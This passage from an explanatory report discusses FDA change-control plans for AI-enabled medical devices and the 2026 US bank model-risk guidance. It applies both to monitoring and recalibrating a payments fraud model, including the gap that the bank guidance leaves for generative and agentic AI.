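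Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 version of the guidance recommends including only a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and setting clear boundaries for automatic updates. A planned change that departs from the agreed methods will probably need a new application.

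The payments company could copy this structure by listing the thresholds it may use, the evidence it needs before each step and the changes that require a fresh review. The plan should call for evidence after each change as well as before it, because testing an updated device on existing records shows how its outputs differ, but not how doctors will respond to them. These plans cover changes to the device, so a company also needs triggers for review when the device stays the same but its surroundings change.

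Few manufacturers seem to use the option. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers of AI-enabled devices had no such plan. There is therefore little experience to learn from, though low use doesn't show that the plans work badly.

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The new version, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. If they differ persistently by more than a set amount, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance also recommends watching for changes in products, clients and market conditions.

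This is sensible for most models, but a bank could easily misapply it to a model that prevents harm. For example, recalibrating the payments model to the fraud recorded after launch would let some of the prevented fraud return. The guidance's list of changes to watch for doesn't include the model's own effects, so a bank should add them to its monitoring plan.

The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It would therefore cover a traditional fraud score at a large bank, but might not cover an AI agent that acts on the score.

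Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for assessing whether the Fed's guidance on AI is fit for the future. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Bowman expects banks to rely on other risk-management practices for generative and agentic AI. The OCC, another bank regulator, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.
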